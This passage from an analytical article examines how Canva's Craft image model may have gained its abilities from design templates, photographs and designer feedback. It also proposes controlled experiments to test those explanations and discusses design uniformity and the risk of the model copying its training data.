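The photographs inside the templates partly explain what Craft produces. A travel poster may contain a beach, a CV may contain a portrait, and an advertisement may contain a bottle of shampoo against a plain background. Designers chose these pictures because they looked good, so the pictures are probably better on average than those scraped from the web. Composing a product shot is also similar to layout work, since someone has to decide where the bottle goes, how large it is and how much space to leave around it.

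The templates may not have contained enough photographs. Three million templates with one photograph each contain at most three million different photographs, and fewer if designers reuse popular ones. Recraft trains on billions of images. Templates also tend to put words on or beside their photographs, so a model trained only on templates might add a headline to a portrait when nobody had asked for one. Because templates have layers, engineers can avoid this by taking the photograph out and training on it separately. Canva would then have trained directly on photographs, whether or not the photographers had licensed that use.

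Canva may have used other pictures too, which its launch statement doesn't rule out. Craft could also contain parts that were already trained. Tang and colleagues, for example, compressed their designs with an encoder from Wan 2.1, an Alibaba video model. Such an encoder has learned a lot about textures and edges from its own training, and a company could use one and still reasonably say it had trained its image model from scratch. There is no public evidence that Canva did this with Craft.

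Post-training is a good explanation for Craft's high placings but a poorer one for its underlying ability. The public ranking counts which images people prefer, so a model tuned on designers' preferences has been trained on something very similar to what the ranking measures. Feedback can push a model towards more natural skin or softer light, but it works by choosing among images the model can already make, so Craft must have learned what faces look like somewhere else.

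The two-part structure probably helps with composition, because a planning model can place a bottle slightly off centre and reserve room for a slogan before the rendering model draws anything. According to EconoTimes, Canva says the structure also lets users change individual elements while the rest of the picture stays the same. Neither advantage makes the bottle's glass look more realistic.

Canva's researchers also had experience with photographic images. The Thai news site posttoday (2026) reports that the Leonardo team helped develop Craft. The Letter Two reported that by October 2025 Canva was already offering Lucid Origin, a text-to-image model that came from its purchase of Leonardo. Constellation Research's *Canva revamps its platform with Canva AI 2.0* says Canva's research unit has more than 100 people and describes the Leonardo team as the foundation of the company's AI strategy.

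People who have built one image model know how to filter pictures, write captions and fix strange hands, and they can use that knowledge in the next model without reusing any data. It is possible that Craft's developers also used Lucid Origin to generate photorealistic training pictures. That would explain the puzzle, and part of Craft's skill would then have come indirectly from Lucid Origin's training data.

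The most likely explanation is that Craft learned from a great many photographs, whether in templates or elsewhere, and that an experienced team then used people's preferences to refine the results. The templates may have helped through the pictures they contained, but then much of the credit for Craft's portraits belongs to the photographers rather than the designers who arranged the page.

### How Canva could find out

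Canva could separate these explanations by training several versions of Craft that each differ in one respect. Every version would get the same number of training pictures and the same computing time. The full version would use templates, plans taken from their layers, a planning model and feedback from designers.

| Change to the full version | What it would mean if the results were just as good |
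|---|---|
| Use flat images of the same templates, with AI-written captions and estimated plans | The layers added little |
| Use photographs instead of templates | The templates added little |
| Remove the planning model and train the rendering model on requests alone | The two-part structure added little |
| Leave out the designers' feedback | Post-training added little |

*A controlled comparison for Craft.*

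Designers from outside Canva would then write the requests and judge the results without knowing which version had made them. They would need to score menus, posters, portraits and product shots separately, because the templates' effect could differ for each. If the version trained on photographs made equally good portraits but misaligned its menus, the templates would explain only the better menus. Software could check the spelling, which would make the comparison less dependent on taste.

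The effect of one factor could also depend on another. Removing the planning model might do little harm to a model trained on templates, which would already have learned about layout, but a lot to one trained on photographs. To detect this, Canva would have to test combinations of changes as well as single changes.

Training five full-sized models would be expensive, but Canva could use smaller ones. Small models don't always behave like large ones, but a big difference among the small models would still be informative.

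A cheaper experiment would be to train a small model without one kind of template, such as menus. If its menus were much worse but its posters were just as good, menu designers would have evidence that their work matters. If its menus were nearly as good, the model would have learned enough from posters and price lists, and no particular group of designers would be essential. Canva could use such results to divide AI royalties by contribution. It would learn little about any single designer, since removing fifty templates from millions would change the results too little to measure.

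### From a flat image back to layers

Craft doesn't produce layered designs, which is odd if it learned from layered templates. Its planning model decides where the heading goes, and its rendering model then draws the heading into the picture. If the café owner wants to change a price, she has to convert the image with Magic Layers. EMARKETER's *Canva’s Magic Layers reframes the AI creative workflow* explains that this tool uses the Canva Design Model, the foundational model Canva presented in October 2025, to rebuild a flat image as editable text boxes, objects and a background.

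Tang and colleagues describe two difficult tasks in this kind of conversion. The software has to find the exact outline of each object and paint in whatever was hidden behind it. When the café owner moves the coffee cup, the software has to invent the part of the table the cup was covering, because Craft never drew it. With text, it has to recognise the words and find a matching font. A template needs no such guesswork because its designer added the table, the cup and the words separately.

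The Design Model's output is more like a template than Craft's is. Storyboard18's *Canva rolls out new AI features, including editable design generation* (2025) reports that Canva trained the model on its design library and that it generates editable layers and objects. Because its output has the same form as its training data, it would show more directly than Craft what a model can learn from templates. But The Letter Two reported that Canva released no benchmark results for the Design Model and described it only as medium-sized. Outsiders therefore can't compare the two models to see what Canva gained or lost by having Craft produce flat images.

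Generating a picture and then splitting it is also slow. *ProtoDiffusion* produced layered designs directly from text 19.1 times faster than a system that used the same underlying model to generate a flat image and then split it. Canva's researchers can generate layers directly too, so the company must have had other reasons to make Craft's output flat, though it has not explained them. A flat image suits photorealistic scenes, where shadows and reflections cross from one object to another, and works in any software that uses the public API. Canva may also have wanted a model it could compare with rivals, which are mostly flat image generators.

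### Uniform designs and near-copies

A model trained on templates may follow their conventions too closely. If most café menus in the data have a photograph at the top and a serif heading below it, Craft will tend to make menus like that unless the user asks for something else. Preference training can strengthen this tendency by rewarding designs that most people like over unusual ones that a few people love.

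An Australian experiment suggests that people may not correct for this themselves. Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar. Participants who used an AI image generator came up with fewer and less varied ideas than those who didn't, and they stayed closer to the example they had been shown. The experiment didn't involve Canva or menus, but a café owner in a hurry is probably even more likely to accept the first acceptable layout.

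Templates can also make designs look alike, since thousands of cafés can use the same one and end up with the same menu layout. Craft at least generates a new picture each time. It makes Canva's designs more alike only if its menus vary less than the templates people would have chosen instead, and nobody appears to have measured that.

Close copying is a different risk, and researchers have studied it more. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most heavily repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, which were the most likely to be copied, and generated 500 images from each one's caption. Among the resulting 175 million images, they found close copies of only about a hundred training pictures.

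That result is reassuring for most Creators, but templates may be more vulnerable than ordinary photographs. Also in 2023, Ryan Webster found that image models sometimes reproduce most of a training picture and vary only part of it, such as the pattern on an otherwise identical sofa. He called these copies "template verbatims". They are harder to detect because a simple comparison of whole pictures may miss the match. He found them even in models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Canva's library contains many designs that differ in this way, with the same layout in another colour or language.

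Illustrators may be more at risk of having their work copied than layout designers. Suppose 5,000 different templates contain the same drawing of a croissant. Even if Canva removed every duplicate template, the drawing would still appear 5,000 times in the training data. The model might then learn to reproduce it almost exactly, while learning only general patterns from the layouts around it.

The size of the dataset makes it easier for Canva to keep Craft from memorising templates. Tony Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) found that image models learn to make good pictures well before they start to memorise particular ones, and that the gap grows with the number of training examples. With millions of templates, Canva would have had plenty of time to stop the main training before Craft memorised much. Memorisation is a greater risk when engineers fine-tune a model on a small, hand-picked set,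 because it may train on each example many times. A designer whose poster was chosen for such a set would have contributed more than most to Craft, and the poster would also be more likely to be copied.

Users can also imitate a design on purpose. Storyboard18 reported in 2025 that Canva's AI assistant could replicate the art style of any existing design. This doesn't require memorisation, because the user supplies the design to imitate. A Creator may mind it as much as memorisation, and opting out of training might not prevent it.

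Canva does not appear to have published a test of how often Craft copies its training data. Canva could run one fairly easily by giving Craft the descriptions of training templates, then searching the template library for close matches to whole pages and single elements of the results. A Creator can try a crude version by asking Craft for designs like her own best-known ones. If Craft returned a line-for-line copy of one of her drawings, she would have good evidence that Canva had trained on her work, but she would learn very little from any other result because models reproduce only a tiny share of their training data.
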